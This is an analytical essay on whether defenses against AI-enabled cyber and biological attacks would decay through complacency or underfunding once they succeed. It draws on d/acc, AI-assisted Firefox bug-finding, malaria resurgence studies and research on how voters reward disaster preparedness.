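# Maintenance and complacency in a defense-dominant world

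## What it would mean for a hardened world to stay hardened

Advanced AI could make it easier for a small group to break into computer networks or to engineer a disease. Governments and companies can respond by controlling who gets the technology and what it will do for them. They can also try to make the attacks fail, with software that has few flaws left to exploit, buildings whose ventilation carries little infection from room to room, and monitoring that picks up an outbreak within days. Some people who favor making attacks fail hope for a world so well protected that no central authority needs to watch everyone. Even if such a world can be built, it might not last, because after thirty years in which attacks mostly failed, people might no longer be doing the work that made them fail.

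A *defense-dominant state* exists when protecting against a class of attack is reliably easier or cheaper than carrying it out. High mountains put a small country in this state against invasion, because an invader needs far more troops to take a pass than the defenders need to hold it. The term applies to one class of attack at a time, so the same country may be helpless against influenza. *Hardening* means changing systems, buildings, institutions or populations so that attacks on them fail or do little harm. A school that installs good air filters has hardened itself against airborne disease. *Upkeep* is the recurring money, work and attention that keeps a defense at its present strength. At the school, somebody has to buy and fit new filters and notice when the fan has stopped. *Complacency* is a fall in effort caused by the belief that a threat has passed. The school is complacent if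 it gives up on filters because nobody has caught anything serious there in ten years. Giving up on them for lack of money would leave the air just as bad, but it would not be complacency.

### Where the hope comes from

The best-known version of the hope comes from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain. His November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology (Fortune, 2023). Buterin (2023) shared much of that enthusiasm but argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He proposed d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that make protection easier, ahead of those that make attack easier. The d also stands for decentralization, democracy and "differential". D/acc covers physical infrastructure,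 biology, computer security and what he calls info-defense, meaning tools against problems such as misinformation, where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is.

Much of the appeal of a defense-dominant world is political. Buterin credits mountains with helping Switzerland survive as a country that gives so much power to its cantons. He argues that a more secure internet would leave less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and that faster vaccines would leave less reason to go after people who spread a disease. By the time he discussed the essay with 80,000 Hours in 2024, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had already opened a program for companies building defensive technology.

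In biology, Buterin wants a world hardened against airborne pandemics "by default", with public health "woven into the fabric of civilization". His model is the nineteenth-century water engineering that defeated cholera. The model is good but awkward, because people in a city with clean water rarely think about cholera, yet a utility has to treat the water every day to keep it clean.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from software. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why the team is optimistic (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before a fix exists). Browser security has so far favored attackers, because they need only one flaw while defenders must find them all, and because months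 of skilled human work could turn up flaws that automated tools missed. The team argues that "the defects are finite", and that once a machine can find whatever the best human researchers can, discovery becomes easy for everyone and attackers lose that edge.

The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), writing that the technology favors defenders provided they can keep up with patching their software and getting the patches to users quickly. Mozilla also worries, in a footnote, that if AI-written code outgrows human comprehension, new bugs might accumulate at least as fast as the tools find old ones.

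### A pandemic that comes to nothing

*d/acc* (Buterin, January 2025) restated the program and opened with a scene set in 2042. The news reports a possible new pandemic in your city. You are used to such reports coming to nothing, and wastewater monitoring and social media analysis caught the last two real threats early enough to stop them completely. This one looks worse, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday, and an update already lets your pocket air tester detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Two months later the outbreak is over. With transmission already heavily reduced by air filtering, it was enough for 60% of people to put on a mask when a tester beeped and stay home when they tested positive. Simulations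 suggest that twenty years earlier the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

It is a deliberately undramatic story, and its point is how little anyone has to do. But a good deal has to be in working order on the day the virus arrives:

- Someone collects wastewater samples and runs the laboratory, including in all the years with nothing to find. Someone else keeps up the analysis of social media.
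- The makers of the air testers are still in business, or somebody has taken over their software, and can push out an update within a day. Owners keep the devices charged.
- Building managers replace filters and pay for the electricity to run the fans. Most of the protection comes from here, before anybody knows there is a virus.
- Medical facilities around the world keep vaccine-making equipment in repair and employ people who can use it.
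- Many thousands of participants go on sharing air-quality readings, and programmers maintain the cryptography that keeps those readings private.
- Most of the public has masks and home tests within reach and still bothers to use them, after two earlier pandemics that never arrived.

At the start of the scene, most people take no action and rely on the filters. That may be complacency, or it may be reasonable trust in a system that works. Which it is depends on the state of the filters, which the people relying on them probably don't know.

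A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. The *reproduction number* is the average number of new infections caused by one infection, and an outbreak can grow only when it is above 1. Call its unprotected value R₀. Let f be the share of transmission that filtering removes and c the share of infected people who follow the protocol, and assume, generously, that those people infect nobody. Then

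R = R₀ × (1 − f) × (1 − c).

Buterin gives a figure only for c, which is 0.6, so the other numbers here are made up. Suppose that R₀ is 5 and that well-kept filters remove 60% of transmission. Then R is 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a hundred imported cases lead to about 500 in all before the outbreak dies out. If the filters clog until they remove only 40%, R becomes 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the outbreak grows even though the public is behaving as well as before. R also rises to 1.2 if the filters stay clean but compliance falls to 40%. Because outbreaks grow once R passes 1, a gradual decline in upkeep can turn an outbreak that would have died out into an epidemic. In a year without a new virus, a city where upkeep has declined looks the same as one where it hasn't.

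Buterin does see a funding problem. Avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary business models, he writes, so some important open-source projects need continuing outside support. He has helped design schemes to provide it, and he admits that one of them funded projects "in front of people's eyeballs" and gave nothing to the obscure components that other software depends on. A wastewater laboratory in a quiet year is just as easy to overlook. Elsewhere in the essay, arguing for the ability to pause AI computing in an emergency, he estimates that one year of wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of work "under conditions of complacency". If the ratio is anything like that, people who believe they are safe will make very little progress on protecting themselves.

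### Resilience, and who pays for it

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out that controls on AI systems get harder to enforce as training costs fall and more developers can build a system of given ability. They therefore want more *adaptation*, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a company's staff into giving access to sensitive information. The company can make staff names and contact details hard to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails (avoidance). It can train staff and limit who may open sensitive files, so that fewer emails succeed (defense). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less (remedy).

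Bernardi and colleagues define *resilience* as the capacity to adapt, which in practice means continually repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it does for a society that hardened itself thoroughly and then stopped reassessing its risks. Such a society could still resist and absorb a great deal while its old defenses held, but under Bernardi and colleagues' definition it stopped being resilient when it stopped repeating the cycle. Their definition is more useful for asking what happens over decades.

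Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts at resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as procedures for responding to a cyberattack, are fairly mature, but others, such as software for detecting AI-generated content, are not. For most, there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI-related harms. In biosecurity, one study they cite suggests that attackers have the advantage today and that AI may increase it. So for disease, at least, the world has not yet reached the defense-dominant state it would need to maintain.

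Governments, companies and philanthropists all put some money into resilience. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in total. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, and OpenAI separately committed $50 million to work that includes public understanding of AI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, including technical work on resilience. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Bengio and colleagues argue that resilience is underfunded because its benefits spread across everybody, so each party has reason to spend too little, and because AI developers bear only part of the risks they create. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as a job for companies, governments and others simultaneously, which is surely right, but it doesn't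 say who should pay. Much of the money also comes as seed grants, prizes and research funds, which are meant for starting projects, while upkeep needs funding every year.

### The case for pessimism

Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. Defenses decay without upkeep.
2. Success removes the visible reason to pay for upkeep.
3. Effort follows visible threat.
4. So upkeep falls below what the defenses need.
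5. The gap stays hidden until an attack.
6. For some threats, that attack may be too severe to learn from.

The first four steps predict decline, the fifth explains why nobody corrects it in time, and the sixth makes it more than a nuisance. Without the sixth, the argument predicts a cycle of lapse, damage and repair, which is expensive and sometimes deadly, but which societies have ways of living with. Evidence could support or undermine each step.

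*Decay.* Old network equipment is an easy example of defenses decaying without maintenance. CyberScoop reports that skilled hacking groups have successfully exploited forgotten firmware and routers whose manufacturers closed long ago. Those routers became less secure without anyone tampering with them, because people found flaws and no one was left to issue a fix. A defense that stayed strong for decades after people stopped working on it would count against the premise that defenses need upkeep. A region that stayed free of malaria after its control program ended might be one such case.

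*Success and visibility.* A year without illness in the school looks the same whether the filters stopped a virus or no virus came. Some other defenses leave evidence of their success. The monitoring system in Buterin's scene has stopped two pandemics, and its managers could presumably cite them when asking a finance ministry for funding. If agencies with similar records of interceptions have kept their budgets through long quiet periods, the second premise holds for only some kinds of protection.

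The claim that fear sets the level of maintenance effort is about how people and budgets behave. It would be wrong wherever something else sets that level, such as a legal duty, an earmarked charge, a professional habit, or a machine that does the job regardless. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it for a catastrophic attack is another example. Evidence against the claim would be effort that stayed level while public concern rose and fell.

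*Falling below the need.* The "so" in this step assumes that if effort falls, it falls too far. But less effort can still be enough if the threat really has shrunk or protection is getting cheaper. Mozilla's account of cheap bug-finding describes the second case, where the same security would cost less each year. A defense whose budget dropped for years while its measured strength held steady would show that this step fails, even if the three premises before it were true.

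*Hidden gaps.* Strength is hard to measure in peacetime. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed indicators of how exposed a country is to AI-related risks, how well it could cope with a shock, and how well it is preparing for later ones. When they tried these on Australia using public data, up-to-date figures were often hard to find, and without an agreed standard of adequate resilience they could not easily say whether Australia had enough. They also concede that their method takes a snapshot of something that keeps changing. However, organizations can test their defenses by attacking themselves, as Mozilla does with an internal team, and frequent small attacks may reveal decay with little effort. The premise is doubtful if such tests regularly find decay and somebody then repairs it.

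*Severity.* Buterin's optimism rests on past cases, such as London's smog and the ozone layer, in which one version of a civilization's technology caused a problem and the next version fixed it, though he insists that this takes deliberate effort. The pattern requires that the people harmed by the earlier version can still build the later one. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some AI risks could cause permanent damage if a harmful process runs unchecked even for a while. Evidence that societies can recover from the worst attacks, or that milder attacks reliably come first, would weaken this concern. Historical evidence is limited here because it includes only disasters that someone survived to record.

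### Decline without complacency

A defense can also weaken even if no one becomes complacent. The defenders may run out of money or skilled people. They may decide, knowing the risk, that something else matters more. Or they may keep doing what they did before while the attackers get better.

Slow patching in industry can look like complacency even when it has other causes. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reproduces a 2024 survey by the security firm TXOne Networks, with 150 respondents, about the computers that run industrial equipment. Only 15% of the organizations applied patches monthly or more often. When asked about the main barriers, 48% of respondents named a shortage of staff or expertise, which is a lack of means, and 47% named concern about downtime. A plant manager who puts off a patch because installing it would stop production knows about the threat and is making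 a choice, perhaps a bad one.

AI makes the stronger attacker the most pressing case. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to secure critical software with a model it had not made generally available. Four months later, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the benefit as "a window of time" for finding and fixing flaws before models of similar ability spread, and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. A firm that patched at the same rate throughout that period could be less safe at the end than at the start, even if nobody's attitude had changed.

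These causes can overlap. A finance minister who cuts a monitoring program after an open debate has made a deliberate decision, but it is also a complacent one if the minister's reason was that epidemics are a thing of the past. The shortage of engineers in the patching survey may exist because managers ten years earlier saw no need to train them. A falling budget or a slow patching rate is therefore weak evidence of complacency on its own. Diagnosing complacency also requires knowing what the people in charge believed about the threat, whether they had the means to do more, and whether the attackers' capabilities had changed.

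## Defenses that hold by themselves and defenses that need upkeep

The pessimistic argument assumes that defenses decay without upkeep. The history of malaria supports this assumption in dozens of countries and contradicts it in dozens of others. The disease usually came back in countries that reduced it and then relaxed their efforts, but it mostly stayed away once a country had eliminated every local infection. Many of those countries have stayed mostly free of malaria even though they stopped spraying and infected travelers still arrive every year.

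A protected condition is a *self-sustaining state* if it recovers from a small disturbance without special effort, and a *maintained state* if it lasts only while effort continues. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in the first kind of state because it rolls back when nudged. A marble held on a slope by a finger is in the second, though it looks just as still while the finger holds it.

### What sets the level of malaria

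People catch malaria from mosquitoes that have bitten an infected person. The disease's reproduction number, R, therefore depends on how well local mosquitoes carry the parasite between people and how long an infected person stays infectious. Insecticide on bedroom walls reduces transmission by mosquitoes until it wears off, and drugs shorten the infectious period, but neither usually changes R₀, the value of R without protection. Suppose spraying lowers R from 3 to 0.5 in a village. When the spraying stops, the mosquitoes recover and R rises back to 3. If any parasites remain, or a traveler brings some in, malaria returns to its old level. Lowering R₀ itself takes slower changes, such as building better houses or draining marshes.

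How far does one imported case spread? It causes R new cases on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the total number of further cases is

R + R² + R³ + … = R / (1 − R).

| R | Further cases per imported case | Further cases from 1,000 imported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 0.04 | about 42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 19,000 |
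| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

("No limit" means that the sum never settles. A real epidemic ends when people become immune or a government steps in.)

The further R is below 1, the less upkeep a country's defenses need. If R is 0.04, neglect could raise it twentyfold, to 0.8, and every chain of infection would still die out. If R is 0.9, an increase of just over 11% is enough for an epidemic.

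### Where malaria came back

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, tried to collect every documented return of the disease. They defined a *resurgence* as a rise in malaria that lasted longer than a single year or season in a place where control measures had earlier suppressed it. In August 2011 they searched medical databases, including those of the World Health Organization (WHO), for "malaria" together with words such as "resurgence", and checked the reference lists of what they found. From 927 records they kept 208 reports, which described 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s.

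Two reviewers then classified every suggested cause, often several for the same resurgence. For 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%), at least one source cited a weakened control program as a cause. For 44, sources cited changes that favored malaria, such as the arrival of migrant workers or new irrigation that gave mosquitoes more places to breed. Sources cited resistance to drugs or insecticides for only 24.

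Funding shortages were the most common reason malaria programs weakened, accounting for 37 of the 68 cases (54%) according to the body of the paper, or 39 (57%) according to its abstract. The categories overlap, and 32 cases (47%) fall under "complacency and other issues with poor execution". That category includes both managers who thought malaria was finished and managers who ran their programs badly, so 32 is at best an upper limit on the cases involving complacency. In 17 cases the program was deliberately stopped, often because it had only been a pilot.

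India's malaria control declined without complacency. The American aid agency USAID supplied the insecticide DDT for an eradication program, and annual cases fell from an estimated 100 million early in the twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the American commitment ended, India couldn't buy or make enough DDT, and its supply fell more than 30% short in 1965–66. By 1976 it had 6 million cases a year. DDT resistance was widespread, but Cohen and colleagues don't regard it as a primary cause, because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were effective.

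In Swaziland (now Eswatini), malaria control worked so well that by the 1950s the disease no longer seemed to be a public health problem. The program was then cut from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s. Meanwhile, sugar plantations brought in large numbers of workers from Mozambique, many of them possibly infected, which made malaria harder to control. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed the cuts.

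Mauritius comes closest to pure complacency. After the island was officially certified as having eliminated malaria, the authorities stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, although they apparently had enough money to continue. A natural disaster then allowed malaria to return. Zanzibar is harder to classify because its president, Sheikh Karume, deliberately suspended a successful spraying program, but did so in the false belief that Africans were "malaria-proof". On the main island, the share of people infected rose from under 5% in 1967 to 54% in 1973.

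Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes (16%) came with in-depth analysis, and the rest were assertions. Weakened programs were also the most common cause among those 45, accounting for 27 of them. Cohen and colleagues add that people who work for a national program may be slow to blame it. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* (Yukich and Chitnis, 2017) points out a more basic limitation, that the review includes only places where malaria returned. The 91% is the share of resurgences that involved a weakened program, so it doesn't show how often weakened programs end in resurgence, which a finance ministry would want to know before cutting a budget.

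The speed at which malaria returns varies a great deal. At Garki in northern Nigeria, an experimental program cut infection from around half the population to under 5%, but infection quickly returned to around half when the program ended. Yukich and Chitnis also describe a low-transmission area where about three years of intensive spraying cut infections by nearly 90%. The researchers reported no resurgence after spraying stopped, yet after almost ten years infections were as common as in an unsprayed area nearby. In China's Huai River Basin, health authorities had nearly eliminated malaria by 1988 and then reduced staff, budgets and mosquito control. According to *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination*, these reductions were the leading reason for a resurgence that began in 2003. An auditor who visited either of the last two places five years after the cuts might well have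 concluded that they had done no harm.

### Where it stayed away

*A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) supplied part of the missing comparison by checking 99 national malaria elimination programs with known outcomes against the list of resurgences. Of the 49 countries that tried and failed to eliminate malaria, 36 (73%) later had a resurgence. Of the 50 that succeeded, only four (8%) did, and two of those four have since become malaria-free again.

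This is odd under the standard theory, because the mosquitoes are still there, few of the 50 countries do much to hold down transmission, and travelers keep bringing the parasite in. Getting close to zero cases didn't have the same effect. Sri Lanka got down to six locally acquired cases in 1963, stopped spraying, and had more than half a million cases six years later.

Thirty of the countries that succeeded recorded 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 caught locally. Smith and colleagues estimate an average R of about 0.04, or one local infection for every 25 imported ones. A few large outbreaks pull that average up, and about 85% of the yearly estimates are below 0.01. They conclude that transmission has fallen at least 50-fold since malaria was endemic (present all the time). That conclusion fits the pooled counts better, since they give an R of about 0.02, while the average of 0.04 implies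 only a 25-fold fall. Both values are far below 1, and the true R is probably lower still because health services miss many imported cases.

One explanation is that the successful countries were different to begin with. They were richer, with an average national income per person of $7,598 against $2,069, had about three times as many doctors per head, and had less malaria in 1900. If these differences fully explain their success, then they could eliminate malaria because they were becoming safe anyway, and eliminating it did nothing to make them safe. A poor country that copied them would then get no lasting benefit.

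This is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. Fourteen countries have kept malaria out with a lower income per person than South Korea, the poorest country to eliminate it and then have a resurgence. And once Smith and colleagues allowed for whether a country had eliminated malaria, none of income, doctors or the level of malaria in 1900 significantly predicted resurgence. That is a weak test, since only four countries that eliminated malaria had a resurgence, and income came fairly close to significance (p = 0.077).

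The other explanation is that elimination itself changes a country, mainly through medical treatment. Where malaria is common, adults acquire *clinical immunity*, which lets them carry the parasite without feeling ill. They don't go to a clinic, and an untreated infection can pass to mosquitoes on and off for six to eight months. This immunity fades after some years without malaria, so an infected person then develops a fever around the tenth day and sees a doctor. In the deadliest form of malaria, the parasite needs about 12 days to mature into a stage that can infect a mosquito, so prompt treatment leaves the patient only slightly infectious, and for a few days at most. The parasite then needs roughly two more weeks to develop inside a mosquito, which gives health workers time to trace the people around the patient.

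Smith and colleagues also consider changes in the mosquitoes. In South Africa, DDT wiped out one important species across much of its range, and the species stayed rare for a while after the country switched to another insecticide. Malaria came back when mosquitoes resistant to the new insecticide arrived.

Finally, most imported cases turn up in cities, where travelers mainly go and malaria transmits poorly. In more than half of the countries that still have malaria, the average R in areas over four hours' travel from a large town is more than 100 times the urban figure. The reassuring figure of 0.04 therefore largely reflects transmission in cities. Smith and colleagues think malaria would spread explosively in some remote parts of malaria-free countries if anyone carried it there.

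### One place, two stable states

If treatment works as Smith and colleagues describe, the same district, with the same mosquitoes and clinics, could stay malaria-free or stay malarious depending only on its recent past, which is called *bistability*. *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* (Keegan and Dushoff, 2013) uses a simple model to find out when this happens. The model has one reproduction number for people without immunity and another for people with clinical immunity, who feel fine and stay infectious for longer. In one run these were 0.75 and about 2.6. When 5% of a population without immunity caught malaria, the disease died out. When malaria was already established and control measures brought the two numbers down to the same values, it fell to a lower level and stayed there because immune carriers kept spreading it.

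The model depends on immune carriers infecting more people over the whole course of an infection than other patients do. Keegan and Dushoff consider this plausible but unsettled. Immune carriers seem to be less infectious per mosquito bite but to stay infectious for much longer.

Smith and colleagues' model has two thresholds for R₀. Below the lower one, malaria dies out without any mosquito control. Above the upper one, only continued mosquito control keeps it away. Between the two, a country has to suppress malaria until clinical immunity has faded, and can then relax control. Estimates cited by Keegan and Dushoff suggest that this takes three to five years without new infections. Stopping a program just before immunity has faded leaves almost no lasting benefit from the money spent, even though continuing a little longer might have ended the need to spend on mosquito control.

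In this middle range, the premise about decay is wrong, or at least badly put. Elimination shifts the work of protection from a special program, which is easy to cut, to ordinary clinics that voters use. Somebody still has to staff the clinics, stock the drugs and recognize a disease that few doctors there have ever seen. But the clinics exist for other reasons, and people would notice within days if they closed.

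This may not be possible where malaria is worst. Yukich and Chitnis note that none of the 30 countries with estimates of R is in sub-Saharan Africa. In their own simulations, a population of 10,000 received mosquito nets in four rounds, three years apart, then none for 20 years. They varied the original level of transmission, the number of imported infections and the quality of treatment. Stopping was safe in only a few scenarios, those with little transmission to begin with, malaria at or near elimination, good surveillance and effective treatment of most cases.

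### Since the aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States abruptly stopped much of its funding for malaria control, in effect an unplanned experiment in withdrawing upkeep. According to *Prioritising in a crisis*, the end of the main US program, the President's Malaria Initiative, took away technical expertise as well as money. *African leaders and regional institutions* reports that 40% of planned campaigns to distribute nets were delayed and 30% of campaigns that give children preventive drugs during the malaria season were disrupted. The Global Fund, the other major funder, has cut its 2026–2028 allocations to countries by 18% on average.

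That last figure is from allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), where Jaishree Raman, who runs a malaria laboratory at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, describes the results in the region. Zimbabwe reported 65,399 cases in the first quarter of 2026, almost twice as many as a year before. Mozambique's cases rose 55% in the first six weeks of the year. But Raman attributes much of the increase to severe floods in both countries. Cases also rose after the floods in South Africa, which pays for nearly all of its own program.

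Malaria fell elsewhere. Burkina Faso had 32% fewer cases and 44% fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). In Malawi, cases dropped from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to about 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. The head of Malawi's national malaria program, quoted in allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026), attributes much of the drop to nets that the country handed out in 2024 and 2025. Nets keep protecting people after the money to replace them is gone, so Malawi may partly be relying on protection it already had.

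Malaria cases were already rising worldwide before the cuts. WHO estimates that there were 282 million in 2024, about 9 million more than in 2023. Progress toward elimination also continued during the year of the cuts, and three more countries were certified malaria-free in 2025, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). The cuts have clearly disrupted malaria work, but their effect on the disease can't yet be separated from the effects of floods, resistance and older trends. If past resurgences, which were slow, are a guide, data from the years when today's nets wear out will be more informative than data from 2026.

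### Smallpox, filters, sewers and code

Smallpox eradication is the obvious example of a defense that needs almost no upkeep. Vaccination had to continue everywhere until the last case, after which every country could stop, and Smith and colleagues put the savings at about $450 for each dollar invested. Measles vaccination can't stop in the same way, because the virus still circulates and every year brings a new group of unprotected children. A country that has eliminated malaria still has plenty of imported cases and is safe because R is tiny. With smallpox, countries are safe whatever the value of R, because there is nowhere left to import cases from. R has been growing, since most people born after vaccination stopped have no immunity. The only remaining task is to guard the laboratory stocks in the United States and Russia. If the virus ever got out, the world would be less ready for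 it than it was in 1970.

Air filtration is a defense that needs upkeep, but some parts of the system last much longer than others. Ducts and room layouts may last fifty years with little attention, so a neglected building can still have most of the expensive equipment but get little of the benefit.

Wastewater monitoring needs even more regular work, since it gives warning only while sampling continues and lowers R only if somebody acts on the results. People who catch malaria after it has been eliminated tend to fall ill and go to a clinic, which gives malaria surveillance some help in finding cases. Wastewater monitoring is most valuable for infections that nobody has yet seen a doctor about, so its staff have to search for them.

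Memory-safe code comes closest to holding by itself. Many serious software flaws let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't touch. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) rejects code that could do this, unless the programmer asks for an exception. This protection doesn't wear out, and it still catches these mistakes when a programmer is careless. However, it covers only one family of flaws. A memory-safe program can still accept a stolen password, and it may rely on older components written in an unsafe language. Someone also has to choose a safe language again for the next program.

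### An adversary who can wait

The stability that Smith and colleagues found applies to malaria parasites that arrive by chance, in whoever happens to be carrying them. The averages are much less reassuring against an attacker who can choose where and when to strike.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a country's imported cases reaches a remote district where R is 3, and the rest go to cities where R is 0.02. The average R is about 0.02. With a few hundred imported cases a year, the country could easily go decades without an epidemic, and its officials would have very good data suggesting that it was safe. But an attacker would choose to start an outbreak in the district.

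An attacker can also watch and wait for a defense to lapse, whereas a natural outbreak does great harm only if it happens to arrive during a lapse. Suppose a defense has a 2% chance each year of a serious lapse, perhaps because a contract dispute leaves filters unchanged for months. The attacker needs only one, and the chance of at least one over thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

An attacker can also choose the size of the disturbance, and a self-sustaining state is only guaranteed to recover from small ones. Ten thousand simultaneous infections would lead to about 400 more at an R of 0.04, which a health service could probably handle, but to 90,000 more at an R of 0.9. In a bistable system, a large enough outbreak could push the population into the bad state, although for malaria this would take a while because clinical immunity builds up only after repeated infections. Worse, an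 attacker may be able to raise R by picking or engineering a pathogen that gets around the defense, much as resistant mosquitoes raised it in South Africa without anyone directing them.

Eradication ended the natural threat of smallpox, but each further year without vaccination leaves the population more vulnerable to an attack by anyone who could obtain or rebuild the virus.

Waiting for a lapse does have drawbacks for attackers. Groups break up, members get caught or lose interest, and few outsiders can tell which month a city's filters are at their worst. A hacker who saves up a secret software flaw may find it useless after a team like Mozilla's has found and fixed the same one. Defenders can add to these drawbacks by repairing lapses quickly and keeping the locations of those lapses secret. But secrecy would also hide the lapses from legislators and voters, who would have to pay for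 the repairs.

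## Why prevention loses money when it works

Voters and legislators have trouble judging a defense even when nothing is secret. Everyone notices when a levee fails. But if a town raises its levees and then stays dry for twenty years, voters can only tell whether the work helped by comparing each spring's high water with the height of the old levees, and hardly anyone does that.

Timing also discourages prevention, because the town pays for its levees now and benefits only when a flood comes. If the chance of a serious flood in any given year is 1 in 30, the chance of one during a mayor's four-year term is 1 − (29/30)⁴, or about 13%. A mayor who raises taxes to build higher levees will probably have to defend the increase at the next election without a flood to justify it. Households face a similar choice, which *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes as paying a certain cost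 now or risking a much larger one later. The paper notes that relatively few people in flood-prone parts of the United States have bought flood insurance voluntarily.

This reasoning underlies two premises of the pessimistic argument: that success removes the visible reason to pay for upkeep, and that effort follows visible threat. The evidence on how people behave is more mixed than this reasoning suggests, and most of it comes from American floods and storms.

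### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with votes in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programs into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For each county, they added up spending over the three years before an election, divided it by population, and took the logarithm of that figure plus one, so that a county that received nothing scores zero. They estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote share of the president's party. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

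Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters care about disaster relief but not prevention. But voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no votes, even though the results were easy to see. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them directly. Whether a benefit is private or shared may matter much more to voters than whether the money is spent before or after a disaster. If so, it would still be hard to win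 support for funding clean air or wastewater monitoring, which benefit everyone at once.

Some simpler explanations didn't fit the evidence. If voters were crediting the wrong president for slow projects, projects begun and finished within a single term should have earned more votes, but they didn't. Large projects also earned no more votes than small ones.

Federal spending largely matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. For each dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and one cent before the 2004 election. The 2004 figure rises to five cents if it includes grants to fire departments, which grew enormously after September 11, 2001. In that case spending did respond to a visible threat, shifting from floods toward terrorism. When disaster damage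 in a county rose, however, relief spending rose too, but preparedness spending did not detectably change. Healy and Malhotra suspect that only very prominent disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina in 2005, can change it.

### How $1 becomes $15

The same study is the source of a much-repeated figure, that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of damage. The calculation has four steps:

1. Across counties, 1% more preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles went with 0.105% less disaster damage in the current one.
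2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar, in one cycle.
4. The benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks. With 4% annual interest and preparedness losing 6% of its value a year, each four-year cycle is worth less than the last by a factor of 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. The sum 7.37/1.47 + 7.37/1.47² + … comes to about $15.

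The figure is much less precise than it sounds, because the uncertainty in the first step alone would allow anything from about $3 to about $28. It is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return less if governments did the most urgent ones first. Other estimates are similar, though. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15.

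The fourth step matters most for upkeep. Healy and Malhotra took their 6% from an estimate of how fast American manufacturers' machinery and buildings wear out. If a neglected defense lost 20% of its value a year instead, the same formula would give about $5. The spending would still be worthwhile, but the return would be two-thirds lower than they reported.

### What voters say they want

Votes show only indirectly what people want, and surveys that ask them directly give a different picture. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparing. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as a problem to explain because it is significantly below half, but it is far above the 6% or so that preparedness received in Healy and Malhotra's data.

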